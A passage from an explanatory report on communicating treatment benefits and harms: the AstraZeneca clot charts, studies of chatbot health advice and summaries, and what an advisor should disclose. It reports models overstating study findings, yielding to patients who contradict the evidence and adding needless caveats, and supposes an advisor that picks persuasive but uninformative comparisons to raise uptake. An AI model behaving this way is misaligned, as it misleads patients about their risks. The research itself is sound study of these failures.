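Voluntary reports can also create false alarms. The Vaccine Benefit Risk Expert Working Group (2021), which advised the UK authorities, heard that reports of menstrual disorders had risen as vaccine use and media coverage increased. Menstrual changes are common without vaccination, and voluntary reports include no unvaccinated group for comparison. The number of clotting cases also depended partly on judgement. Of the 79 cases in early April, experts classed nine as confirmed, 14 as probable and 56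 as possible.

Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues therefore rate analyses of voluntary reports as low-quality evidence, and studies that compare similar people or the same people over time as higher-quality. Several such studies supported a link between the vaccine and clots in the veins of the brain, but their estimates ranged from 0.25 to 3 extra cases per million people vaccinated. Studies also found that Covid-19 caused these clots, probably more often than the vaccine did.

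How soon a harm is detected also depends on who gets the treatment. The UK vaccinated older people first, while several European countries initially gave the AstraZeneca vaccine to younger people, who turned out to be at higher risk. Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues think this helps explain why countries such as Denmark and Germany detected the problem earlier. The average risk among early British recipients would have been a poor estimate of a 25-year-old's risk.

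### The AstraZeneca charts

On 7 April 2021, the MHRA announced a possible link between the AstraZeneca vaccine and blood clots. The Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication at the University of Cambridge drew charts for the national broadcast about it. Its *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) compares the clots with the intensive-care admissions that vaccination would prevent over 16 weeks, both per 100,000 people, at three levels of exposure to the virus. Low exposure means 2 infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the UK's rate in March 2021. Medium exposure means 6, as in February, and high exposure means 20, as at the peak of the second wave.

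| Age | Serious clots caused | Admissions prevented, low exposure | Admissions prevented, medium exposure | Admissions prevented, high exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |

Clots outnumber prevented admissions only for people in their twenties at low exposure. An average across the five age groups would have hidden this. If the groups were equally large, vaccination at low exposure would prevent 6.8 admissions for every 0.6 clots it caused. On the day of the announcement, the JCVI, which advises the government on vaccines, recommended offering a different vaccine to people under 30 without underlying health conditions.

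Alexandra Freeman, the centre's director, explains the comparison in the BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021). Freeman argues that how people feel about a risk depends on its consequences as well as its probability, so comparing a fatal clot with an equally likely lottery win doesn't help anyone decide. The best comparison is the risk of the same event with and without treatment. That comparison was of little use here because this kind of clot almost never occurs without a trigger, so the centre chose intensive care, which seemed about as serious as the clots.

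Some of the charts' simplifications made the vaccine look worse than it was. The charts left out other hospital admissions, long Covid and the benefit of not infecting other people. They also stopped at 16 weeks, although protection lasts longer and the clot risk comes only at vaccination.

The clot figures counted only cases reported by 31 March and turned out to be too low. The later estimate for people under 50 is equivalent to 2.2 per 100,000, two to four times the charts' figures for those ages. If that rate applied to people in their thirties, the benefit at low exposure would only slightly exceed the harm.

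Infections were also falling, to about 0.6 per 10,000 a day by the end of April, and the Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021) added a chart for very low exposure. If the benefit falls in proportion to infections, the vaccine would prevent only about 0.8 admissions per 100,000 people in their thirties, the same as the original estimate of clots. On 7 May, the JCVI extended its advice to people aged 30 to 39. By July, the Vaccine Benefit Risk Expert Working Group had heard of no new clotting cases in people under 40 vaccinated after these changes, presumably because few of them received this vaccine.

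### How people responded to the charts

In *Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19*, Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues (2024) tested versions of the charts in two online experiments in Germany. In the first, 824 people saw the low-exposure chart, the high-exposure chart or no chart. On a scale from 1 to 7, people who saw a chart rated the vaccine's risk at 3.6 on average, compared with 4.2 among those who saw none. Seeing a chart did not change people's willingness to have the vaccine.

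In the second experiment, 986 unvaccinated people also judged how likely they were to get a clot from the vaccine. The charts didn't affect these judgments either, and it didn't matter whether the numbers appeared in a table, with circles or with human figures. Felgendreff and colleagues suggest that the charts made the vaccine seem less risky overall by showing its benefits alongside the clots. They also note a weakness in the design, which is that the icons showed the people affected but not the rest of the 100,000, so viewers could not see how rare the clots were.

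The charts were meant to inform people, not persuade them, so an unchanged willingness to be vaccinated doesn't mean they failed. The similar answers to the low-exposure and high-exposure charts are more worrying, because the high-exposure chart shows about nine times as many admissions prevented. Many participants may have taken away only a general impression that benefits exceed harms. The main results also average over people aged 20 to 69, although the low-exposure chart supports vaccination at 65 and counts against it at 25. Neither experiment included a question about what the chart showed for someone of the participant's own age, which would have tested understanding more directly.

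*Preference for AstraZeneca vaccine declines* (Medical Xpress, 2021) describes a survey of 4,896 adults in the UK in the first half of April. It found that more people than before believed the AstraZeneca vaccine caused clots and fewer preferred it, but confidence in Covid-19 vaccines in general was still higher than in late 2020. The survey did not test the charts, but it suggests that news of a rare harm can change which vaccine people choose without putting them off vaccination.

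Less relevant comparisons can be more persuasive. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* describes a randomised trial with 8,998 people in the United States and the UK. eLife reports that comparing a vaccine's side effects with deaths in motor vehicles raised willingness to take it by 2.4 percentage points, or by 6.1 points when the label "very low risk" was added. A comparison with deaths from Covid-19 had no apparent effect, although preventing those deaths is the reason to be vaccinated. An AI advisor that learned to maximise uptake could favour the motor vehicle comparison, which gives people no information about the vaccine's benefits.

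### How much weight severe harm should get

Prieto-Alhambra and colleagues know of no accepted threshold for how far a vaccine's benefits must exceed its risks. They say only that the balance must be very favourable, because vaccines are given to healthy people.

Any such judgement depends on how bad a clot is compared with an admission to intensive care. Of the first 79 people with reported clots, 19 died, and 18% of all 445 cases were fatal. Dividing the number of admissions the vaccine prevents by the number of clots it causes gives a break-even weight, which is how many times as bad as an admission a clot would have to be for the harms to equal the benefits. Using the charts' original figures for low exposure, the weight is 0.7 for people in their twenties, 3.4 in their thirties, 11 in their forties, 26 in their fifties and 70 in their sixties. Reasonable people in their thirties could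 disagree about whether to have the vaccine, but someone of 65 would need an extreme view of how bad clots are to refuse it on these grounds.

An expected value calculation can count a death as much worse than a hospital stay, as long as it weights each outcome by its probability. Some people want to give disasters more weight than this. Suppose one treatment shortens everyone's life by a day, and another shortens the life of one person in 10,000 by 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The expected loss is one day in both cases. Someone who gives disasters extra weight would choose the first treatment, even if they don't think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

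Expected value is easiest to defend for a health service, which makes the same decision for millions of people. Across that many people, some rare losses are almost certain to occur and the gains are almost certain to outnumber them, so giving the losses extra weight makes the total worse. A health service can also compensate the people it harms. According to the law firm Leigh Day's *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026), the UK inquiry concluded that the vaccination programme saved many lives, acknowledged that side effects had seriously injured or killed some people, and said the government must ensure they and their families get proper support.

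Caution about a fatal clot can be rational, because a person can't average that loss over many decisions and nothing can compensate for it. The same is true of dying of Covid-19, so this is not a reason to look only at the harms of treatment. A better argument for caution is that early estimates of a rare harm may be far too low, as they were for the clots. This supports using the upper end of the estimated range until the data improve. Estimates of the benefits need the same scrutiny, since infections could rise again and make the benefits larger.

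Using the CVaR as a strict rule would be hard to justify. Suppose a planner rejected any policy under which the worst-affected quarter of people did worse on average. The planner would have to reject giving the invented drug to everyone, which would lose 100 recoveries if there were no way to separate the groups. The planner might even have to reject treating only group A, because the average effect on the worst-affected quarter would be somewhere between −90 points and zero. The choice of a quarter instead of a tenth is also arbitrary. The CVaR is more useful as a warning that an average conceals large losses.

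### What an advisor must disclose about severe harms

An advisor that reports only its recommendation decides for readers how much weight to give severe harms. To decide for themselves, readers need the probability and severity of the harm, the benefit for the same number of people, and the period and conditions both figures apply to. For example, in April 2021 an advisor could have told a healthy 35-year-old that among 100,000 people their age, the vaccine would cause about 0.8 serious clots, roughly a quarter of them fatal, and prevent about 2.7 intensive-care admissions over 16 weeks if infections stayed at the March level. It should have added that the clot figure came from recent voluntary reports and could rise.

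If nobody has reported a serious harm, the advisor should say how many similar people the evidence covers and how high the risk could still be. "No cases among 100 people your age, so the risk could be as high as 3%" is much more informative than "no known serious risks".

Readers also need to know about their alternatives, including waiting. The Winton Centre noted that an equally effective vaccine without the clot risk would be the better choice if it were available immediately, but any delay would leave people exposed to the virus. The charts' figures give a rough limit on how long waiting was worthwhile. At low exposure, and counting a clot as equal to an admission, the limit was 22 weeks for someone in their twenties, about five weeks for someone in their thirties, and less than two days for someone in their sixties.

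The advisor must give the date of its figures and update them. If it had still been quoting the April 2021 estimate of 4 clots per million at the end of 2022, it would have given a 30-year-old a figure less than a fifth of the risk then estimated for people under 50.

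## How AI chatbots describe treatment effects today

When someone asks a general chatbot whether a drug works, it usually writes an answer based on its training text, web searches, or both. Unlike the prediction models in earlier sections, it usually doesn't estimate effects from data on treated and untreated people. The effect it describes is therefore usually an average that researchers have already published. If a user mentions being 70 and having kidney disease, the answer may refer to both facts, but it contains no estimate for such people unless a source reported one. Some AI agents can analyse experimental data, as in Wong and Creux's test at Airbnb, but a patient rarely has trial data to give them.

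A chatbot may describe a treatment without having read the details about who benefits. A trial report may describe subgroups in its tables and discussion but not in its abstract, which is often the only free part. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) tested one language model and found that, in some fields, it usually rated a paper's main result as stronger when given the abstract than when given the discussion. Chatbots that search the web may read even less. In a test reported in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited.

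### Summaries that claim more than the study

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most were summaries of abstracts from leading medical and science journals, and 600 were summaries of full medical articles. The researchers looked for three kinds of broad claim:

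- generics, which are present-tense statements about a whole category without a quantifier, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events";
- other results in the present tense, such as "the drug lowers blood pressure" where the original reported that it lowered blood pressure in one trial;
- recommendations, such as "doctors should offer the drug" where the original only described a result.

One of the trials found that weekly doses of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but did not affect their body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 turned this into the claim that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling their blood sugar. This leaves out the comparison with placebo, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index.

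The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim. The "accuracy" prompt told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | "Accuracy" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
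| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Broad claims were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the output of DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 than in the original abstracts, depending on the model and the prompt. Asking for accuracy made broad claims more common for every model that received both prompts except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all the models, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). The reason is unknown, but Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it.

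Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, had the opposite effect. At a temperature of 0, the least random value, the odds of a broad claim were 76% lower than at 0.7. Few patients can use this finding, because many chatbot apps don't let users change the temperature.

Summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they made broad claims. This is weak reassurance about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose summaries contained broad claims twice as often as the abstracts did. Peters and Chin-Yee count ChatGPT-4.5 among the six models that did differ, but its p-value of 0.047 is above the 0.025 threshold they set for this analysis. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 made broad claims at almost identical rates, so it would be a mistake to call one faithful and the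 other not.

#### Chatbots and human experts

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared chatbot summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for doctors. The expert summaries were not detectably more likely than the articles to contain broad claims. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the chatbot summaries as in the expert summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70).

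The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 30% of expert summaries contained a broad claim, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the chatbots' share at about 68%, just over twice as high. The ratio also doesn't describe chatbots in general, because the comparison included only GPT-4 versions and DeepSeek and left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the originals. It doesn't describe human writers in general either, as Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge, because university press offices have more reason to exaggerate than experts writing for doctors.

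#### Does a broader claim count as an error?

The main published criticism, from Grawitch's blog post *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, is that the researchers measured changes in wording rather than mistakes about the evidence. They counted a summary as too broad whenever it went beyond the original text, even if the broader claim was true. Abstracts are also an unusually cautious standard. Scientists routinely generalise much further in their discussion sections, and readers expect a summary to explain what a result means.

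Peters and Chin-Yee had already conceded part of this, writing that broad claims are sometimes justified and that they didn't assess whether these were. They argue that a user who asks only for a summary should get the original claim. That is a good argument about summaries, but people who ask a chatbot about a treatment usually want to know what will happen if they take it, so some generalisation is unavoidable.

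The measure also misses an error that matters more here, the omission of differences between groups. Suppose the abstract for the invented drug reads, "Recovery was 10 percentage points higher with the drug." A summary that repeated this sentence would pass, but it could mislead the quarter of patients in group B, because neither text mentions that the drug lowers recovery in that group.

Grawitch also tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article, using ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models did not reliably broaden the article's claims. Grawitch calls this an anecdote, and a test on one article can't show that newer models have stopped overgeneralising.

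### How people and chatbots interpret generics

A generic statement is hard to prove wrong because it doesn't specify how many people it covers. "The drug improves recovery" could mean that it helps everyone, most people, or people on average. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different readers interpret such sentences the same way.

The survey included 192 laypeople, none with more than an undergraduate degree, and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine. It also included 50 sets of answers each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. There were 18 research conclusions, each in three versions: a generic ("statins reduce…"), a past-tense claim ("statins reduced…") and a hedged claim with "might" or "the study suggests". Each respondent saw one version of each conclusion and rated, on five-point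 scales, how widely it applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it.

The table shows how ratings of generics differed from laypeople's, in points.

| Group | How widely it applies | Credibility | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
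| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Scientists from other fields and other experts did not differ significantly from laypeople, but these groups were small. Peters and colleagues conclude that knowledge of the field, more than education in general, makes readers cautious. A researcher who writes "the treatment reduces anxiety" may therefore wrongly assume that readers will infer the claim's limits.

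Across all respondents, past-tense and hedged claims were rated as applying less widely than generics, by about a third of a point. Respondents also found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, so writers don't have to exaggerate to be believed. They found hedged claims less credible. Changing a claim from generic to past tense lowered psychologists' ratings of how widely it applies by about half a point more than laypeople's. It lowered the chatbots' ratings less than laypeople's, if at all.

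Respondents also chose the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Among people, 64% preferred "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and 6% preferred the plain generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, on the grounds that it was easiest for non-experts to understand and use. DeepSeek chose "this study suggests" 56% of the time, which was closer to the human answers.

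A chatbot's ratings don't show how it will write a summary, and 50 answers from one model can't be treated as answers from 50 people. The preference for generics is more direct evidence of how chatbots write because it concerns wording, and it fits the earlier finding that they often replace narrower claims with generics. The survey did not test whether readers of a generic expect the treatment to help everyone. The phrase "how widely it applies" could refer to who will benefit or to the population in which the average holds.

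### Newer models

All the models in these two studies are now at least a generation old. Two other studies, from October 2026, tested newer models and found errors in opposite directions.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested research agents, which search for sources and write long reports with citations. For each main conclusion, one AI model collected evidence for it from the cited documents and another collected evidence that limited or contradicted it. A third scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence, from 1 (not at all) to 5. This answers part of Grawitch's objection, because it compares conclusions with the evidence in the cited documents rather than the wording of an abstract.

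The researchers consider a conclusion materially misleading if it scores 3 or more. On the largest of four sets of questions, the share of conclusions that did so was 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5, 60% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Scores of 4 or 5 were rare except for Gemini, which received them on 35% of its conclusions. Reading the cited documents in full seemed to reduce the problem. The questions were not specifically medical, and the scores depend on the judgement of other AI models.

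To study unnecessary caution, Liao, Huang and colleagues (*Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, 2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers so that the paragraphs would hold up under peer review. They counted qualifications that nothing in the paragraph supported, such as a statement that the results "do not by themselves establish" a conclusion. Earlier GPT versions rarely added these. GPT-5.5 and later versions added them more often, and GPT-6 Astra added the most. It weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted 0.4%.

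Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's changes against the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no useful information. Asking the models for scientific accuracy was enough to make them add qualifications, whereas they added almost none when asked only to polish the text.

Asking for accuracy produced broader claims in the 2025 study but more caveats in the 2026 study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first study tested summaries of medical and general science papers and the second tested revisions of computer science papers. More caveats don't necessarily give patients better information. "Results may vary between individuals" is true of almost any treatment. A patient considering the invented drug needs to know that it lowers recovery in group B and how to find out whether they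 are in that group.

No known test has checked whether the 2026 models keep subgroup warnings when they summarise medical trials, or whether they distinguish credible subgroup findings from chance ones. Researchers could easily run such a test by giving a model reports of trials in which a known subgroup is harmed and counting how often its summaries mention that subgroup.

### Facts that would change the advice

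A subgroup warning helps only if someone knows which subgroup the user is in. Doctors find this out by asking, but in 2024 chatbots almost never asked. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3 222 short questions, such as "How can I quickly lower my blood pressure?" Physicians rated the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

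From 22% (Claude) to 43% (Llama) of answers had a fault serious enough to count as problematic. From 5% (Claude) to about 13% (GPT-4o and Llama) could harm a patient. The most common fault was failing to ask about the patient's history when the answer depended on it.

Many of the dangerous answers gave everyone advice that suits most people. Gemini recommended potassium-rich foods for high blood pressure, but these foods can cause fatal heart problems in people with chronic kidney disease. GPT-4o suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, although water can kill a young infant. Kidney disease and age are effect modifiers that change the effect from benefit to harm, and asking one question would reveal either of them.

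Only one physician rated each answer. The researchers chose questions with a high potential for harm, so the rates don't show how often ordinary health conversations go wrong. The rates also don't show whether a doctor replying to the same one-line message would do better, because the researchers had no answers from doctors for comparison.

More recent work suggests that the problem remains. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) reports that leading models often fail to notice missing facts about the patient and instead give a general answer or a list of possible answers with caveats. The paper proposes a system that first works out the possible answers to a query, then asks the few questions that would distinguish between them. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of advice on how urgently to seek care, includes cases in which the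 correct response is to ask for more information, and a chatbot that guesses instead fails these cases even if its guess is right.

A chatbot can have the right facts and still give them the wrong weight. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) gave models cases in which the patient contradicted the medical findings, for example by denying that they drank when blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of its correct judgements in these cases, and DeepSeek abandoned 6%. The test used only 40 cases, so these percentages are imprecise.

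#### Recommendations compared with expected benefit

Most tests of health advice compare it with a doctor's opinion. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) could also compare it with estimates of how much each patient would gain. They used a survey in which 137 US physicians had decided which preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on smoking, to discuss with two hypothetical patients. An earlier study had estimated how many years of life each service would add for each patient, with larger gains for patients at higher risk.

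Seven models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek ranked the services much as the physicians had, with an average correlation of 0.83. Where physicians disagreed, the models often left out advice on diet, exercise and weight. In short visits, 38% of physicians were likely to raise these subjects, compared with 9% of the physicians the models simulated. The estimates suggest that such advice extends life more than many physicians assume, so the models exaggerated a mistake that physicians already make.

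Several models still chose services with a higher average gain than those the physicians chose, partly because the models chose fewer services. No model reached the best possible selection. The models' resemblance to physicians is less surprising because the researchers told them to act as individual physicians and follow the May 2017 guidelines. The study can't show what the same models would recommend to a patient who asked them directly, and most of the models were small or fast versions that have since been replaced by newer ones.

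### Ratings with and without the user's circumstances

Two studies measured how much safer advice looks to a judge who knows nothing about the user. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. Another AI model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first for a generic user and then for a user with a particular profile. Professionals wrote the profiles to represent people with low, medium or high vulnerability, based on factors such as illness, debt and isolation.

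For highly vulnerable users, the typical rating fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose. The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to each question. This raised the rating for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, but the two ratings still differed by about one point. In health questions, the facts people said they would mention were nearly the same as those professionals considered most relevant. Users' failure to mention relevant facts therefore explains only part of the problem.

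Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, applied the same method to real conversations. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their full histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated 21% to 26% of these conversations as high-risk, depending on the country.

For 5,657 of the conversations, the researchers could build a profile of the user from earlier chats. When the judge saw this profile, the share of conversations it rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. In India, for example, the share rose from 29% to 44%. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it, while fewer than 10% of the high-risk ones moved to low-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, by 26 to 30 points, because an exercise plan that suits a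 healthy adult can injure someone recovering from surgery.

These results are less conclusive than they look. The profile contains what ChatGPT could have known from earlier chats, but the model may not have had access to those chats when it answered. If it did not, the ratings show the danger of missing information rather than a failure to use it. An AI judge may also give a lower rating after reading a long list of illnesses, whatever the advice. Neither study checked its AI judge's ratings against those of a panel of clinicians or measured anyone's health outcomes.

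Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found no steady improvement as OpenAI released new models. Without the profiles, the high-risk share rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell in India and Nigeria with GPT-5.2. The study scored each conversation by its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to fail. If newer models encourage longer conversations, as the researchers suggest they may, that alone could explain some of the rise.

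### Tailoring by evidence and tailoring by stereotype

Personal details should change the advice when they change the treatment's effect, the person's risk or the options open to them. Advice that changes because of a group label unrelated to any of these follows a stereotype. Both kinds of advice vary from person to person, so they can look alike.

Several studies detect stereotyping by changing only the patient's demographic label. In the largest, described by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1.7 million model outputs across 32 social and demographic variations. Changing the patient's identity while holding the clinical facts constant changed recommendations on urgency, tests and referrals. *Dr. Bias* (Kondrup and Imouza, 2025) reports that the models were more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black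 and homeless or as Black and transgender.

Kondrup and Imouza generated 42,000 answers for 84 patient profiles and found that intersex and Indigenous patients got advice that was harder to read. Answers for intersex patients required nearly two more years of schooling than answers for men or women, by a standard readability formula. They used one small model, Llama-3-8B, whose answers were very hard to read for everyone. They did not assess whether the recommended treatments differed.

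Newer models' clinical judgements still vary somewhat with a patient's demographic details. In Shen and colleagues' test, the most consistent models, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.90 on an index where 1 means the judgements never changed with those details. The lowest score was 0.68, for a small model that the researchers had trained further on medical text.

A label can also help predict an effect without causing the difference, as age did in the earlier example of older patients. Suppose that 40% of patients in one ethnic group belong to group B, compared with 20% of other patients. The invented drug's average effect is then +4 points in that ethnic group and +12 among everyone else. A chatbot that gave these figures would be accurate, but ethnicity only indicates how likely a patient is to be in group A or group B, so the chatbot should ask which group the patient is in. If it advised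 against the drug because of the patient's ethnicity, it would be wrong for the 60% of that ethnic group who are in group A.

Age and sex are sometimes clues of this kind and sometimes directly relevant. Age matters for babies because their bodies can't handle much water, and pregnancy matters because some drugs damage a fetus. Income usually doesn't change how a drug works, but it may determine whether a patient can afford the drug, so suggesting a cheaper alternative is not stereotyping. The chatbot should explain which of these reasons applies.

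A test would have to change both kinds of detail separately to distinguish evidence from stereotype. For the invented drug, the advice should change when the patient is in group B instead of group A, but stay the same when only the patient's ethnicity changes. The label-swapping studies test only the second condition. A chatbot that recommended the drug to everyone would get a perfect score for consistency, even though 50 fewer people in group B would recover.

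## What an AI recommendation should report, and whether people decide better with it

Researchers can estimate far more about a treatment than most patients want to read, so an advisor has to choose what to include. Every addition makes the rest harder to find. Good information also doesn't guarantee good decisions. In experiments, people ignore correct advice from AI systems, follow wrong advice, and sometimes do worse than they would have alone.

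### What to include

The most useful part of a recommendation may be a question about which group the user is in. Patients who don't know whether they are in group A or group B have a 60% chance of recovery with the invented drug. Planning to find out first, and to take the drug only if they are in group A, raises that chance to 65%. Finding out is worthwhile unless a patient would give up more than 5 percentage points of their chance of recovery to avoid the trouble. Too many questions would drive users away, so the advisor should ask only those whose answers could change its advice. If a drug without side effects raised recovery by 20 percentage points in one group and 15 in the other, the advisor would have no reason to ask which group a user is in, because it would recommend the drug to both.

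Patients also need to know their chance of recovery with and without the treatment. A relative effect alone can mislead them, because "the drug increases recovery by 40%" is true of group A but would also be true of a drug that raised recovery from 5% to 7%. Estimating both chances, however, requires data on people like the patient. An advisor with a reliable relative effect but only a rough estimate of the patient's chance of recovery without treatment should give a range for the absolute effect.

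When no reliable figure exists for the user's group, the advisor can use the overall average, which is usually the most precise number available. It should also say who took part in the study, because an average from patients under 70 is a weaker guide for an 85-year-old.

If the advice depends on a subgroup difference, users need some idea of how strong the evidence for that difference is. A rating such as "moderate credibility" means little to most patients. Explaining how researchers found the difference is more useful, such as whether they predicted it and a second trial confirmed it, or they noticed it after checking 40 characteristics. The advisor can also say what it would recommend if the difference were not real.

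Reporting bounds on the share of people harmed is harder to justify. The invented drug may prevent recovery in up to 30% of group A, but the 70% recovery rate already reflects any such harm. Patients who mistook the 30% for an additional risk might refuse a drug that improves their chances. The figure matters to people who think it is worse to be harmed by a pill than to stay ill without one, so an advisor could offer it as further detail.

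Every recommendation should cover rare severe harms, even when none have been reported. Showing these harms alone can distract people from a much larger benefit, so the AstraZeneca vaccine charts showed blood clots and prevented admissions out of the same number of people.

### Two reports on the invented drug

Suppose that a second large trial has confirmed the difference between groups A and B, and that none of the 3,000 people who took the drug in trials had a life-threatening reaction. An advisor that gives only the average might write:

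> This drug improves recovery. In trials, 60% of patients recovered with it and 50% without it. Recommendation: take it.

A complete report might read:

> The recommendation depends on whether you are in group A or group B, which you can ask your doctor before you decide. In group A, about 70 out of 100 people recover with the drug and 50 without it, so the recommendation is to take it. In group B, about 30 out of 100 people recover with the drug and 50 without it, so the recommendation is not to take it. If you cannot find out your group, the drug is still the better choice, because about 60 out of 100 patients recover with it and 50 without it. Two large trials found the difference between the groups. None of the 3,000 people who took the drug had a life-threatening reaction, but the risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. The drug may also prevent recovery in some people in group A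 who would have recovered without it. Trials cannot show how many, but it is at most 30 in 100, and the figure of 70 already allows for this.

If all 1,000 patients follow the short report, 600 recover. If they all find out their group and follow the complete one, 650 recover. Real readers will be less consistent. Let s be the share of group B who avoid the drug because of the complete report, and r the share of group A who refuse it because the extra information worries or confuses them. Compared with the short report, the number of extra recoveries is

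50s − 150r.

If 80% of group B avoid the drug and 10% of group A refuse it, the complete report produces 25 more recoveries. If group B's share stays at 80% but more than 27% of group A refuse the drug, the complete report does more harm than good. The sentence about preventing recovery in group A is the most likely to put people off, which is a reason to place it last or show it only on request. An experiment could measure these two percentages, s and r, by giving each report to a random half of readers.

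### Showing the numbers

The complete report uses natural frequencies, which are counts such as "70 out of 100 people". These counts include the reference group, so readers don't have to work it out as they would with "a 20% improvement". An icon array shows the same counts as a grid of 100 small figures, with those who recover in a different colour. The vaccine charts in the German experiments left out everyone who was unaffected, so they were not full icon arrays.

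An icon array for group A might label 50 figures "recover anyway", 20 "saved by the drug" and 30 "not helped". These labels imply that the drug harms nobody, but the trial results would be the same if it helped 50 people and harmed 30. Two separate grids, one for people who take the drug and one for people who don't, avoid this mistake.

#### Charts that encourage stereotypes

Charts of group averages can also change what readers think of the people in the groups. Holder and Xiong (2022) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Dispersion vs Disparity*. In the first, 329 people saw the wages of restaurant staff in four groups. Some saw a bar for each group's average, while others saw a dot for each worker, which made the overlap between groups visible. Participants rated their agreement with several explanations for the wage differences on a scale from 0 to 100. Some explanations were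 personal, such as one group working harder, and others were external, such as one group working in a more expensive restaurant.

The charts contained no evidence about causes, but 38% of participants leaned towards agreeing with the personal explanations. People who saw bars agreed with these explanations about 7 points more than people who saw dots. Agreement with external explanations did not differ significantly. Across the four experiments, hiding the variation within groups tended to increase stereotyping.

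The effect was fairly small, and the charts showed outcomes instead of treatment effects. Still, a bar chart of a drug's average effect by ethnic group could easily lead readers to think that everyone in one group responds poorly. An advisor can plot each treated and untreated patient's outcome as a dot, though it can't plot individual effects. The dots show how much the groups overlap and avoid the false certainty that confidence intervals can create.

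#### Interactive tools

Some tools let users choose the group themselves. *XplainAct* (Zhang, Hegde and Mueller, 2025) presents one for exploring data on US counties. The user picks a county on a map and sees the ten counties most like it. They can then widen or narrow this group, change one factor, and see the predicted result. The paper demonstrates the tool with two invented users. One, worried about opioid deaths in her county, tries different factors until she finds that reducing the number of mentally unhealthy days would lower the predicted death rate.

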